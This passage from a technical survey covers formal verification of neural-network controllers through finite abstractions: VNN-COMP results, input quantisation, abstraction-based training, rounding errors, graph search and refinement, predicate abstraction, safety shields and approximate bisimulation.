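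VNN-COMP, an annual contest, tests the tools on open-loop questions using hardware of equal cost. In 2025, eight teams submitted tools and one withdrew. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox, although a different scoring scheme would have swapped NNV and nnenum. The winner combines linear relaxation on graphics processors, a search for the best slopes, and branch and bound, and it uses mixed-integer optimisation on some smaller networks. Its developers say that a feature added that year can more than halve the running time of stability proofs for learned controllers by discarding parts of the input region already ruled out.

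The contest also shows how much the tools have improved on the aircraft networks. Its version of that benchmark has 186 questions about 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, and allows 116 seconds per question. The first verifiers took from seconds to days to answer these questions and never finished some of them.

Building an abstraction requires sound answers, and a high rank does not guarantee them. A wrong answer loses 150 points and a correct one gains 10, but the organisers usually do not know the correct answer. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a counterexample, so a false "safe" goes unpenalised if no counterexample is found. Kaulen and colleagues therefore included two benchmarks with known answers. One consists entirely of networks with hidden counterexamples, and the other encodes a hundred logical formulas, half of them satisfiable. SobolBox, in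 seventh place, bases its "safe" verdicts on sampling, and its developer describes them as unsound, so anyone building an abstraction would have to ignore them.

### A quantiser in front of the network

Input quantisation replaces f(x) with f(q(x)), as described earlier, so the output is constant on each cell. For evenly spaced values, Jia and Rinard round each coordinate separately:

q_i(x_i) = round((x_i − b_i)/s_i)·s_i + b_i,

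where s_i is the spacing and b_i an offset. Suppose every input that satisfies a condition P must lead to an output that satisfies a condition R. The check runs f on each point of the set {q(x) : P(x)} and tests R there. The network's size and internal structure affect only the time per run.

Jia and Rinard wanted to test this on the aircraft networks, but the developers could not release the training data for regulatory reasons. Jia and Rinard instead trained two networks on a table from an open-source version of the system. The table has 32 distances to the intruder, 41 values for each of two angles and 4 for each of two speeds, for a total of 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 points. The quantiser rounds every reading to the nearest point of this table. The test property requires the network to advise a strong left turn when an intruder is near, even if its previous advice was a weak right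 turn. For comparison, Jia and Rinard ran ReluVal, a 2018 verifier based on interval propagation, on the same property without a quantiser.

| Method | 5 layers of 50 neurons | 7 layers of 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal, several processor cores | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
| 60 grid points inside the property's range, one core | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| All 860,672 grid points, one core | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

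On the larger network, enumeration was more than 80,000 times faster. That ratio is dated, since the tools of 2025 are much faster than ReluVal. The last row is still hard to beat, because once the program has stored the outputs for all grid points, it can check any further property by looking them up.

The definition uses q(x) because the quantiser can round a state inside the property's range to a grid point outside it. The property covers intruders at angles from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, and the grid's angles are about 0.157 apart. The quantiser rounds an angle of −0.395 to the grid angle −0.471, which is outside the range. A complete check must include this grid angle. The timing test omits it because its 60 points are only those inside the range, but the run over the whole table covers it.

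There is less evidence on lost accuracy than on speed. The smaller network chose the same action as the table at 96.87 per cent of the grid points, and the larger one at 98.54 per cent. These figures measure how well the networks learned the table, and the quantiser does not affect them because it leaves grid points unchanged. Between grid points, the quantiser changes the advice. For those states, Jia and Rinard rely on earlier simulations in which looking up the nearest table entry avoided collisions effectively, but they did not repeat the simulations with their own networks. In operation, the quantiser added about 2 per cent to the running time.

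Enumeration works only when the network has few inputs. The larger network processed about a million points per second. At that rate, with ten values per input, six inputs would take about a second, twelve inputs about twelve days, and twenty inputs about three million years. Jia and Rinard suggest quantising strongly correlated inputs together, which leaves out combinations that never occur. Camera images, the subject of a later section, have far too many inputs to enumerate.

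For a closed-loop proof, the builder also has to bound the plant over each cell, but the action is now a known constant. This is why two cells were enough for the quantised running example in the previous section, where the constant action −0.8 took [0, 2] to [−0.8, 1.6]. (Bak and Tran applied the same idea to the aircraft system, as a later section describes.)

The drawback, as with the finer rounding described earlier, is that the system no longer settles at zero. The action is constant within a cell, so the distance between two states in the same cell grows by a fifth at every step, just as it does without a controller. From 0.1, the state goes to −0.68, then −0.016, then 0.781, so it comes close to zero and then moves away again. If the task is to hold a position, the controller fails even though the safety proof is correct.

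Enumeration tests the network only at the centres, so the proof covers only the controller with its quantiser. Suppose another network outputs −1.6 + 0.8x for positive x and the mirror image for negative x. It also outputs −0.8 at the centre 1, so it passes the same check. But without the quantiser, it outputs 0 at x = 2, and the next state is 2.4.

Extending the proof to the raw network requires a bound on how far its output can differ from its value at the centre of the cell. For the original controller this is 0.8, since u = −0.8x and no state is more than 1 from the centre of its cell. Widening [−0.8, 1.6] by 0.8 at both ends gives [−1.6, 2.4], the bound that failed before. An engineer who removes the quantiser after verification therefore has to redo the proof.

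### Training the network on cells

A network trained without the quantiser may act badly when the quantiser is added afterwards and its cells are coarse. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses the cells during training. The network receives the lower and upper ends of the current cell in each coordinate instead of the state, so it has twice as many inputs and must choose the same action everywhere in the cell. The simulated plant still moves continuously, and the training algorithm needs no other change. After training, running the network once per cell gives every action for the finite model.

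Jin and colleagues trained controllers for four tasks with fine, intermediate and coarse cells, and the loss of reward depended on the task. Even the coarse cells caused almost no loss when the task was to keep a pendulum upright. Coarser cells did lower the reward for rocking a car out of a valley and for balancing a pole on a cart. With the finest cells, all four controllers eventually performed about as well as controllers trained in the usual way, though two lagged behind for part of the training.

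Fine cells made the models large. The pendulum's controller reached only about 1,100 cells, and checking that its angle stayed within 90 degrees took two seconds. The car's controller reached 1.3 million cells, and the check took about 19 minutes. The program stopped at its limit of ten million cells after more than four hours for the cart and pole, and after about six hours for a platoon of four cars. It had found no violation by then, but this does not rule out violations in the cells it had not reached. The successful proofs also cover only small sets of starting states. For example, the car starts at rest, somewhere in an interval 0.0001 wide.

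Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022), in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, avoided building a model of the whole region. Their networks contain an abstraction layer, a fixed first layer that computes the ends of the cell. For a coordinate that starts at L and has cells of width d, the lower end is

L + d·⌊(x − L)/d⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and the upper end is d higher. Their tool, BBReach, then computes reachable sets, a method that a later section explains. At each step it cuts the current set along the cell boundaries, runs the network once for each piece, moves the pieces forward with the plant's equations and merges neighbouring ones.

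BBReach verified all 28 of its test cases, which covered seven tasks with two to six state coordinates. Polar and Verisig 2.0, which approximate conventional networks by polynomials, verified 24 and 11 cases respectively, although Verisig 2.0 does not accept the ReLU networks used in 14 of the cases. On a network with four layers of 200 neurons, BBReach took 8.2 seconds on one core, compared with 157 seconds for Polar and 1,443 seconds for Verisig 2.0. On one small ReLU network, BBReach took 42.9 seconds and Polar took 3, because the task required fine cells. The largest reported speed-up over Polar, 182 times, compares BBReach on twenty cores with Polar on one.

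The tools also verified different controllers, as BBReach received networks with an abstraction layer and the others received conventional networks trained for the same tasks. The comparison therefore measures training and verification together and does not show that BBReach could verify the networks on which Polar failed. The abstraction layer added between 0.8 and 7.6 seconds to training. The paper calls the reward comparable based on plotted learning curves, but does not quantify any loss of reward.

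A constant action per cell forces the cells to be small wherever the right action changes quickly. In a follow-up, Tian, Zhi and colleagues, in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, let the action vary linearly within the cell. The network sees only the cell and outputs coefficients, and the controller applies them to the exact state:

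u = b + c₁x₁ + … + c_n x_n.

In the running example, a single cell [−2, 2] with b = 0 and c₁ = −0.8 reproduces the original controller. The next state is 0.4x, so the proof needs one cell and the system still settles at zero.

The number of regions needed to reach a set reward fell from 100 to 4 on one small task, from 254 to 16 for the cart and pole, and from 412 to 1 for a quadrotor with twelve state coordinates. With a single region the coefficients never change, so the trained quadrotor controller is one linear function for each control input. This makes the verification result less surprising, and it suggests that some standard tasks do not need a neural network's flexibility.

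The new tool, LinCon, verified all 26 of its cases, while Polar verified 20 and Verisig 2.0 verified 9. It ran up to 438 times faster than Verisig 2.0 on one core. For the quadrotor, it computed 15 steps in 1,054 seconds, while the other two tools timed out after two steps. Training took 6 to 30 per cent longer on the four tasks for which Tian and colleagues report times. They again describe the reward as comparable and show it in plots.

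Researchers have since found other ways to train networks with verification in mind. One VNN-COMP 2025 benchmark uses controllers trained together with a Lyapunov function, a function of the state that must fall along every trajectory and so proves that the system settles. Another uses networks trained to give tight interval bounds. Neither approach requires the controller to act on cells. The linear version is the most attractive of the designs above for a builder who is free to retrain and wants a finite model, provided that the analysis of the plant can handle an action that varies within the cell.

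### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

Rounding can invalidate a proof about exact real numbers in two ways. First, the verifier's calculations may be slightly wrong. Jia and Rinard cite a report that Reluplex occasionally returned false counterexamples for this reason. Second, the deployed network may compute something different from the function that the verifier analysed.

*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* collects documented cases of the second kind. In 2020, Jia and Rinard took a network that a verifier had proved robust in exact arithmetic and constructed inputs that fooled its floating-point version. The same year, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner built a network that satisfies or violates a specification depending on the number of bits used to run it, and they found the same effect in networks used in practice.

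Rounding is much coarser in low-precision networks, which often store each number in only 4 to 8 bits. Each layer multiplies and adds whole numbers, divides the result by a power of two, rounds down and clips the result to the permitted range. This turns the two straight pieces of a ReLU into a staircase, and the number of steps doubles with each extra bit. Exact methods for real-valued networks rely on having few linear pieces, so they become extremely slow on these staircases.

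One remedy is to encode the arithmetic bit by bit and give it to a logic solver. The 2020 report made this up to a thousand times faster than earlier tools by computing some values in advance, using no more bits than each variable needs and removing repeated calculations. The report's proof of the PSPACE-hardness result mentioned earlier uses numbers whose width grows exponentially with the problem. At a fixed width such as 8 bits, running the network once is enough to check a suspected counterexample, so the problem stays in NP. Bit-exact verification at ordinary widths must therefore be slow because of the staircases.

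The other remedy treats rounding as a disturbance. In the running example, if rounding changes u by at most 0.25, the bound [0, 0.8] on the successors of [0, 2] widens to [−0.25, 1.05], which is still safe. Harikishan (2024), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems under Precision Errors*, automates this for closed loops in a tool called Nexus. It first proves the loop safe up to a time limit, assuming that the network's output may be wrong by a chosen amount. It then generates low-precision code whose error provably stays within that amount, using different precisions for different operations. Of twelve benchmarks, Nexus found seven safe with an allowed error of 0.001 and eight with an allowed error of 0.00001. This method suits controllers with continuous outputs. If a network picks from a list of commands, a tiny error can change which one it picks,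 so the verifier must consider every command that the error could cause it to pick.

Some general tools now address rounding too, including PyRAT, which placed third in VNN-COMP 2025 and is designed to keep its bounds valid despite floating-point rounding. The contest also included traffic-sign networks with weights or signals restricted to ±1. Its organisers judged every counterexample by running the network in ordinary floating-point software.

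Networks that act on cells largely avoid the problem, because the builder can run the deployed code on every cell. The piecewise-linear controllers are an exception, since they apply their coefficients to the exact state and round the result. One source of error remains in every design, because the computer also rounds when it works out which cell the state is in. A state just below a boundary may be assigned to the cell above and receive that cell's action. The model covers this if the builder widens each cell by the largest possible rounding error before bounding its successors.

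## Checking the finite model and reading the result

Once the cells and arrows are in place, the next step is to search the finite graph they form. The search produces either a proof of safety or a path to an unsafe state. If it produces a path, someone must then check whether the real system can follow it.

The running example cannot show this, because its state shrinks towards zero from every starting point. Suppose instead that the actuator can push with at most 0.3. Near zero the action is still −0.8x, but from x = 0.375 upwards it stays at −0.3, so the next state is 1.2x − 0.3. At x = 1.5 the push exactly cancels the growth. States nearer to zero shrink, and states farther out grow until they leave [−2, 2]. Since x and −x behave alike, each cell can stand for a range of distances from zero.

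| Cell | Distance from zero | Distance after one step | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.18 | A |
| B | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.18 to 0.66 | A, B |
| C | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.66 to 1.14 | B, C |
| D | 1.2 to 1.6 | 1.14 to 1.62 | C, D, E |
| E | 1.6 to 2 | 1.62 to 2.1 | E, Out |
| Out | more than 2 | not modelled | Out |

### Searching the model

Forward search finds every cell that the model can reach from the allowed starts:

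1. Mark the starting cells.
2. Follow each arrow from a marked cell, mark the cell at its end, and record where the arrow came from.
3. Repeat until no new cell turns up.

If no marked cell is unsafe, the loop is safe for all time. Otherwise, tracing the records back from the unsafe cell to a start gives the counterexample. If the loop always starts within 1 of zero, the starting cells are A, B and C. Their arrows lead only to one another, so the loop is safe.

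Backward search answers the question for all possible starts at once:

1. Mark the unsafe cells.
2. Mark every cell that has at least one arrow to a marked cell.
3. Repeat until nothing changes.

The loop is safe from every cell that stays unmarked. From Out, the search marks E and then D. It stops there, because no other cell has an arrow to D or E. (Bak and Tran search backwards from collisions in the aircraft system, as a later section describes.)

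To find the largest invariant set that the model can prove, a program starts with every safe cell and throws out those that fail:

1. Put all safe cells into a set Z.
2. Remove each cell that has an arrow leading out of Z.
3. Repeat until no cell has to go.

The final Z is a fixed point of step 2, meaning the step no longer changes it. It is the greatest fixed point, because the program removes only cells that no invariant set of cells could contain. In the example, Z begins as {A, B, C, D, E}. The program removes E because it has an arrow to Out, then D because it has an arrow to E. This leaves {A, B, C}, so the interval [−1.2, 1.2] is invariant. The largest invariant interval of the real loop is [−1.5, 1.5], and finer cells would get closer to it. With a fixed controller, this procedure returns exactly the cells that backward search leaves unmarked. It is more useful when the actions have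 not yet been chosen, as with the shields described below.

A reach-avoid proof grows a set instead of shrinking one, and computes a least fixed point:

1. Put the goal cells into a set W.
2. Add each safe cell whose arrows all lead into W.
3. Repeat until no cell qualifies.

From a cell added in round k, the loop reaches the goal within k steps and stays safe on the way. Let A be the goal. B has an arrow to itself, so the procedure never adds it and stops with W = {A}. Yet every state in B reaches A within three steps. The slowest starts at 0.8 and moves to 0.66, 0.49 and then 0.29. If the builder cuts B into four cells of width 0.1, none of them has an arrow to itself. The procedure then adds them one per round, starting with the one nearest to zero, and proves that four steps are enough.

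### Cells that cannot occur

Forward search also identifies some infeasible cells, because any cell it never marks cannot occur. A marked cell may still be infeasible.

Removing the unmarked cells can make a failed proof succeed. Suppose an engineer tries to show, cell by cell, that no single step takes the state out of [−2, 2], and the check fails in E. If the loop always starts within 1 of zero, forward search never marks D or E, so the engineer can delete them, and the check succeeds in the remaining three cells. For the same reason, the engineer can ignore a forbidden command that an open-loop check finds in E.

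Deleting the cells that the search does not reach is valid only for the starting set and disturbances in the model, so a wider starting set requires a new search. A cell cannot be deleted merely because it never appeared in test runs. A later section applies the same idea to the memory contents of a network.

### Requirements that unfold over time

Linear temporal logic can express requirements that are neither safety nor reach-avoid properties, using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, it can express the requirement that whenever a robot's battery is low, the robot must eventually return to its charger.

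To check such a formula, a program labels each cell with the facts the formula uses, such as "battery low". It translates the formula into an automaton, which reads the labels along a path and tracks which requirements are still unmet. The program then searches the product of the two, in which each state pairs a cell with an automaton state. The battery rule needs only two automaton states, "no charge pending" and "charge pending". A violation is a path that ends in a cycle on which a charge is pending and the robot never charges.

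The automaton for the battery rule at most doubles the model, but in general an automaton can grow exponentially with the length of its formula. Marzari and colleagues consider formal verification of this kind intractable for systems with many dimensions or long horizons. Proofs of "eventually" properties are also sensitive to spurious cycles, and even a single arrow from a cell to itself, like the one at B, counts as a cycle.

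### Replaying a counterexample and refining the model

Suppose the loop starts between 1.3 and 1.4. Forward search marks D, follows its arrow to E and arrives at Out, so the counterexample is D, E, Out. Counterexample-guided refinement handles it as follows:

1. Run the real closed loop from several starting states in the first cell of the path. If a run enters the unsafe set, the controller is unsafe and the work is over.
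2. Otherwise, compute which real states can follow the path, one step at a time, until none are left.
3. Split the last cell that real states could reach, so that these states are separated from the ones responsible for the next arrow.
4. Recompute the arrows into and out of the new cells and search again.

Here every run shrinks towards zero. One step takes the starting states to between 1.26 and 1.38, outside E. The arrow from D to E exists only because of states in D above 1.58. Cutting D at 1.45 separates those states from the ones reached after the first step. The successors of the lower part, [1.2, 1.45], lie between 1.14 and 1.44, so its arrows lead only to C and to itself, and the proof succeeds.

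The position of the cut matters. A cut at 1.55 would also remove the path D, E, Out, but the lower part would still have an arrow to the upper part, and a longer path leads out from there, so the program would have to refine again.

A run in step 1 should continue past the length of the path. For example, if the loop may start at 1.55, no real trajectory follows D, E, Out in two steps, so that path is spurious. The controller is still unsafe, because from 1.55 the state moves slowly outwards and leaves [−2, 2] after 13 steps. If the program can only bound the sets in step 2, it may find no failing run but still be unable to rule the path out. It then has to split cells without having determined whether the danger is real.

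Refinement may never end. Suppose the loop can start anywhere within 1.5 of zero. It is safe, because a distance of 1.5 stays the same and all smaller distances shrink. But a cell that contains 1.5 and slightly larger distances has an arrow to the next cell outwards, and from there arrows lead to Out. A program that always cuts cells into three equal parts never cuts at exactly 1.5, so it finds a new spurious path every time. The loop has no safety margin, since the slightest outward disturbance at 1.5 would make it unsafe. Practical tools set a time limit because, as noted earlier, no splitting rule succeeds on every safe system.

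If the network is still in training, a failed check can be used to change the controller as well as the model. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues) puts verification inside the training loop. It trains the network on cells, and when a property fails, it refines the cells and trains again until all properties hold.

### Splitting by logical conditions

Predicate abstraction groups states using a list of conditions, called predicates, such as x ≤ y or x ≥ 7. States that satisfy exactly the same predicates form one abstract state. The single predicate x ≤ y divides states along the diagonal x = y, whereas a grid of boxes would need many small cells to approximate that boundary. With k predicates there can be up to 2^k abstract states, but forward search builds only those it reaches.

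Vinzent and Hoffmann (2021), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, applied this to neural networks that choose from a list of actions. Their state variables are whole numbers within fixed bounds, so the method as tested does not cover continuous states. To decide whether a given action has an arrow from one abstract state to another, a solver looks for a state in the first where the network chooses that action and the action leads into the second. Each check involves only one decision by the network.

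Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann extended the method to actions with several possible outcomes in a 2022 paper of the same title. They tested it on planning puzzles, with networks of two hidden layers and up to 64 neurons per layer. General-purpose solvers were too slow, but the method became practical when a solver for neural networks treated the variables as continuous and a branching search then forced them back to whole numbers. On a sliding-tile puzzle, the method proved 4,839 of 4,900 abstract starting states safe. Listing all reachable states exhausted four gigabytes of memory on every task except a small racing game, where it took less than a second. On that game, predicate abstraction proved nothing until the predicates distinguished every state.

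Verification with a fixed network sometimes took less computation than checking the same puzzle with all actions allowed. The solver queries are harder, but a fixed network starting from a limited set of states visits far fewer abstract states.

In these experiments, people chose the predicates by hand. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) automated the choice in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, using counterexample-guided refinement and starting with no predicates. When the search finds a path to an unsafe state, their program first ignores the network and checks whether the environment allows that sequence of actions. This check takes little compute and rules out many paths. If the sequence is possible, the program finds one concrete run and computes the network's action at each state. If the network chooses the path's action at every state, the policy is unsafe.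 If it chooses a different action at some state s, the abstract state containing s must also contain another state, the witness, where the network does choose the path's action. The program then adds predicates that separate s from the witness, and others that trace this distinction back along the path.

Vinzent and colleagues ran the method on 27 combinations of task and network, with a limit of twelve hours each. It proved 14 policies safe and 6 unsafe, and left 7 undecided. The proofs took from under 9 seconds to almost twelve hours. They also tested nuXmv, a general model checker, given each network as a list of constraints. nuXmv proved none of the policies safe, though it found unsafe paths faster in three of the six unsafe cases. The comparison favours their method because nuXmv was not built for networks, and it does not show how the method would perform against other specialised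 verifiers.

Unlike refinement on continuous states, this loop always ends, given enough time. Each round separates at least two concrete states that were previously grouped together, and there are only finitely many states to separate.

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) objects that the method needs full access to the network, a formal model of the task and hand-made predicates. The review assessed the 2022 version, and automatic refinement addresses only the need for hand-made predicates. Finding good predicates remains difficult. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues tried splitting only on variables that influence the network's choice. This helped in some cases, but no variant was clearly best. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) have since extended the method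 to bound the probability of failure, in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*.

### Overriding the network with a shield

If the counterexample is real, the finite model can still help to repair the controller. A shield is a program that lets the network's action through if it is safe and replaces it otherwise. The builder computes the successors F̂(q, u) of each cell q for every available action u, and changes one step of the greatest fixed point. A cell now stays in Z if at least one action keeps all its successors in Z:

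Z ← {q ∈ Z : F̂(q, u) ⊆ Z for some action u}.

Once Z stops changing, the safe actions in cell q are all those with F̂(q, u) ⊆ Z.

Suppose the actuator in the example can push inwards with strength 0.3, do nothing, or push outwards with strength 0.3. Z is again {A, B, C}. All three actions are safe in A, and pushing inwards or doing nothing is safe in B. Only the inward push is safe in C, because without a push the distance can grow to 1.44, which lies in D. If a network outputs no push in C, the shield replaces it with an inward push. The shield has no safe action in D, although an inward push would save every state below 1.5. A shield with coarse cells also forbids some harmless actions.

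The guarantee holds whatever the network outputs, so the builder does not have to analyse the network and can retrain it freely. The shield can correct the network's actions after training or offer it only safe actions during training. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) notes that both kinds of shield come from the same list of safe actions.

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) computed shields for a bouncing ball, whose state is its height and velocity. The controller may hit the ball every tenth of a second, but a hit works only when the ball is at least four metres up. The ball loses a random part of its speed at each bounce, and it must never come to rest. They obtained most of the arrows in the finite model by simulating the ball from evenly spaced states in each cell. Sampling can miss arrows, so the result is not a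 proof. For comparison, they also used the tool JuliaReach to compute sound bounds on the successors. They tested the sampled shields on a million runs with a controller that chose actions at random, because a trained controller might rarely choose actions the shield has to block.

| Cells | Source of the arrows | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 million | 4 simulated states per cell | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
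| 0.9 million | 16 simulated states per cell | 2 min 14 s | no unsafe run |
| 3.6 million | 16 simulated states per cell | 19 min | no unsafe run |
| 3.6 million | sound bounds, coarse time step | 24 h 30 min | no safe action at the start |
| 3.6 million | sound bounds, fine time step | 41 h 5 min | proved safe |

The sound shield took about 130 times as long as the sampled one on the same grid. With 0.9 million cells, the sound bounds were too loose to yield any shield. The shield in the first row failed because sampling four states per cell missed transitions that mattered.

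Using the shield during training gave better controllers. In a task where a car follows another as closely as possible, the average cost was 6,912 when the network trained under the shield and 11,371 when the shield only corrected it afterwards. A network trained without the shield can come to rely on actions that the shield later forbids.

Large shields are also awkward to store on a small device. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Uppaal Coshy*, merged neighbouring cells with the same safe actions and reduced a bouncing-ball shield from 1.43 million cells to 2,972 regions. Choosing better coordinates reduces the number of cells further, because it shrinks the grid before the search begins. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) reports that a grid over height and velocity needs about 520,000 cells before the search finds any safe ones. With mechanical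 energy in place of height, Uppaal Coshy needed only 1,300 cells and five seconds, again with sampled arrows. The ball's energy changes only when the ball bounces or the controller hits it, so the ball stays in the same energy band between those events.

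## How precision depends on the number of cells

Energy coordinates reduced the computation needed for the bouncing-ball shield by avoiding a fine grid. Halving the width of the cells doubles the number needed along every coordinate.

### What a grid forgets at each step

A grid loses information twice per step, even when the bounds on successors are exact. In the running example with cells of width 0.5, the real state moves from 1.9 to 0.76. The model records only that the state lies in [1.5, 2], so the next state could be anywhere in [0.6, 0.8]. That interval is not a cell, so the model rounds it outward to [0.5, 1]. The next step gives [0.2, 0.4], which rounds to [0, 0.5]. The step after that gives [0, 0.2], which rounds to [0, 0.5] again. The real state keeps shrinking towards zero, but the model can only show that it comes within 0.5 of zero.

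Loose bounds add to this. As noted earlier, separate bounds on 1.2x and u add 0.8h to the largest successor, where h is the cell width. Suppose that zero is a cell boundary, and take a region |x| ≤ R made up of whole cells. The bound on its successors reaches 0.4R + 0.8h, so the model proves that the loop never leaves the region if

0.4R + 0.8h ≤ R, that is, R ≥ 4h/3.

R must be a whole number of cell widths, so the smallest such region is |x| ≤ 2h. Showing that the state stays within 0.2 of zero therefore requires h = 0.1, or 40 cells across [−2, 2].

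With n coordinates of the same range, the count becomes (4/h)ⁿ:

| Cell width h | Smallest region proved | 1 coordinate | 2 coordinates | 3 coordinates | 6 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 8 | 64 | 512 | 262,144 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 40 | 1,600 | 64,000 | 4.1 billion |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 400 | 160,000 | 64 million | 4.1 quadrillion |

The position and velocity of a single drone already take up six coordinates. The number of arrows per cell also grows with the number of coordinates. In the running example, the bound on a cell's successors is 2h wide and usually overlaps three cells. With six such coordinates, each cell can have up to 3⁶ = 729 arrows, or up to about three trillion in total at h = 0.1.

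### A precision formula for contracting systems

A model that takes less computation has one transition per cell, computed from the cell's centre. A proof based on such a model must allow for the distance between real and modelled trajectories, which is bounded if the system is contracting.

Suppose one step of the closed loop multiplies the distance between any two states by at most λ, with λ < 1. Let e_t be the distance between the real state and the modelled one, which is always a cell centre. One step shrinks this distance to at most λe_t, and moving the modelled state to the nearest centre adds at most h/2:

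e_{t+1} ≤ λe_t + h/2.

Applying the inequality t times gives

e_t ≤ λᵗe₀ + (h/2)(1 + λ + λ² + … + λᵗ⁻¹).

The first term dies away and the series approaches 1/(1 − λ), so the lasting error is at most

(h/2)/(1 − λ).

In the running example, λ is 0.4 and cells of width 0.1 give an error of at most 0.083. So if every modelled trajectory stays within 1.9 of zero, the real state stays within 2.

Weaker contraction requires more cells for the same precision. With λ = 0.99 the limit is 50h, compared with 0.83h in the running example, so the same precision requires cells 60 times narrower, which in two coordinates means 3,600 times as many cells.

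### Approximate bisimulation

Girard, Pola and Tabuada (2008), in *Approximately Bisimilar Symbolic Models for Incrementally Stable Switched Systems*, developed this reasoning for plants that switch between finitely many modes. Their models relate to the plant by an approximate bisimulation with precision ε. This is a relation between real and modelled states in which every related pair satisfies three conditions:

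1. The two states are at most ε apart.
2. For every step of the real system, the model has a step with the same action that leads to another related pair.
3. For every step of the model, the real system has such a step too.

An over-approximation satisfies only the first two conditions, with ε equal to zero if we measure distance to the cell. The third limits spurious behaviour. If the model goes more than ε deep into the unsafe set, the real system enters it too.

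The theory assumes incremental stability, meaning that any two trajectories converge if they use the same sequence of modes, wherever they start. If the plant has a continuous action, trajectories must converge when they use the same sequence of actions. The plant in the running example is not incrementally stable, because the distance between two states grows by a fifth per step when both receive the same action, but the closed loop is, because the controller gives the two states different actions.

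To prove incremental stability, Girard and colleagues use a Lyapunov function V(x, y) of two states, which falls at a rate of at least κV as the trajectories converge. Three increasing functions relate V to ordinary distance:

α(‖x − y‖) ≤ V(x, y) ≤ β(‖x − y‖),  |V(x, y) − V(x, z)| ≤ γ(‖y − z‖).

Let τ be the time step and η the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point. The model then has precision ε if

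η ≤ min{γ⁻¹((1 − e^{−κτ})α(ε)), β⁻¹(α(ε))}.

If V is the distance, this reduces to η ≤ (1 − e^{−κτ})ε, which is the formula above with η = h/2 and λ = e^{−κτ}.

Girard and colleagues give the example of a boost converter, a circuit that raises a direct voltage by opening and closing a switch. Its state is a current and a voltage. With κ = 0.014 and τ = 0.5, errors shrink by less than one per cent per step, and the condition becomes η ≤ ε/145. For a precision of 0.026, the model needed 642,001 states to cover a region only 0.4 by 0.1 in rescaled units. Building the model and a controller took less than 60 seconds. A grid with a hundred times the spacing has 85 points, but its precision is 2.6, which is far larger than the region itself.

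In a second example, the controller had to wait a minimum time between switches. The model had 7,696,008 states for a precision of 0.34, and the computation took about 130 seconds. The number of states is eight times the number of grid points because each state also records the current mode and the time since the last switch.

### When errors grow

For the weak controller u = −0.1x, λ is 1.1, and the series in the derivation grows without limit. With h = 0.1, the error can reach 0.8 after 10 steps and 58 after 50. Smaller cells help for a fixed number of steps, but each further step requires cells about a tenth narrower again. Over unlimited time no cell width is small enough. A sound over-approximation still exists, but its paths spread over more and more cells. (Methods without a grid must also deal with growing errors, as a later section explains.)

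*Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (Coppola, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example, the system x⁺ = 2x. On the unbounded domain [1, ∞), it has no approximate bisimulation for any ε. On [1, 16], a model with 16 states achieves ε = 1, because every trajectory leaves within five steps and errors have little time to grow. The cells near 1 must be narrower than those near 16, because an error near 1 doubles more times before the trajectory leaves the domain.

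Coppola and colleagues solve this by letting the permitted error depend on the location. If the error may be up to a third of the modelled state, the cells [1, 2], [2, 4], [4, 8] and so on satisfy the definition even on the unbounded domain, though there are infinitely many of them. They prove that such multi-resolution relations exist for a strictly larger class of systems than the incrementally stable ones. A learned controller may need this flexibility. For example, the loop with the limited actuator in the previous section contracts near zero but expands wherever the push stays constant, so no single λ below one describes it.

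### Choosing the time step

In a contracting system, shortening the time step without shrinking the cells makes the model less precise. Each step rounds the state once, so shorter steps mean more rounding per second and less contraction between roundings to reduce the error. For small τ, 1 − e^{−κτ} is roughly κτ, so halving the step requires cells about half as wide to keep the same precision. If the converter's step were ten times as long, the condition would relax to η ≤ ε/15 and the grid would need only about 1/94 as many points, but the controller could operate the switch only a tenth as often.

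Short steps also create the false loops mentioned earlier. Suppose a state moves right at speed 1 through cells of width 0.1. With a step of τ = 0.05, the successors of [0, 0.1] fill [0.05, 0.15], which overlaps the original cell, so the cell gets an arrow to itself. With τ = 0.2, the successors fill [0.2, 0.3] and the loop disappears. A cell in which the real system can come to rest keeps its loop however long the step is.

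Longer time steps widen the bounds if nearby trajectories move apart. If distances grow by a factor of e^{2τ} over a step of length τ, the region reachable from one cell is 1.5 cells wide for τ = 0.2 but 7.4 cells wide for τ = 1. With three coordinates, the longer step gives each cell transitions to more than 500 cells.

A reasonable first choice is a time step in which a typical state crosses one or two cells, as the vehicle in the maze does at top speed. If the network acts more than once in that time, one step of the model can cover several actions, but the builder must then bound several network decisions in a row.

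### Placing cells where they matter

According to *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, current algorithms either produce small abstractions slowly or large ones quickly. Most of the methods below for making abstractions smaller take more computing time or work only for some systems.

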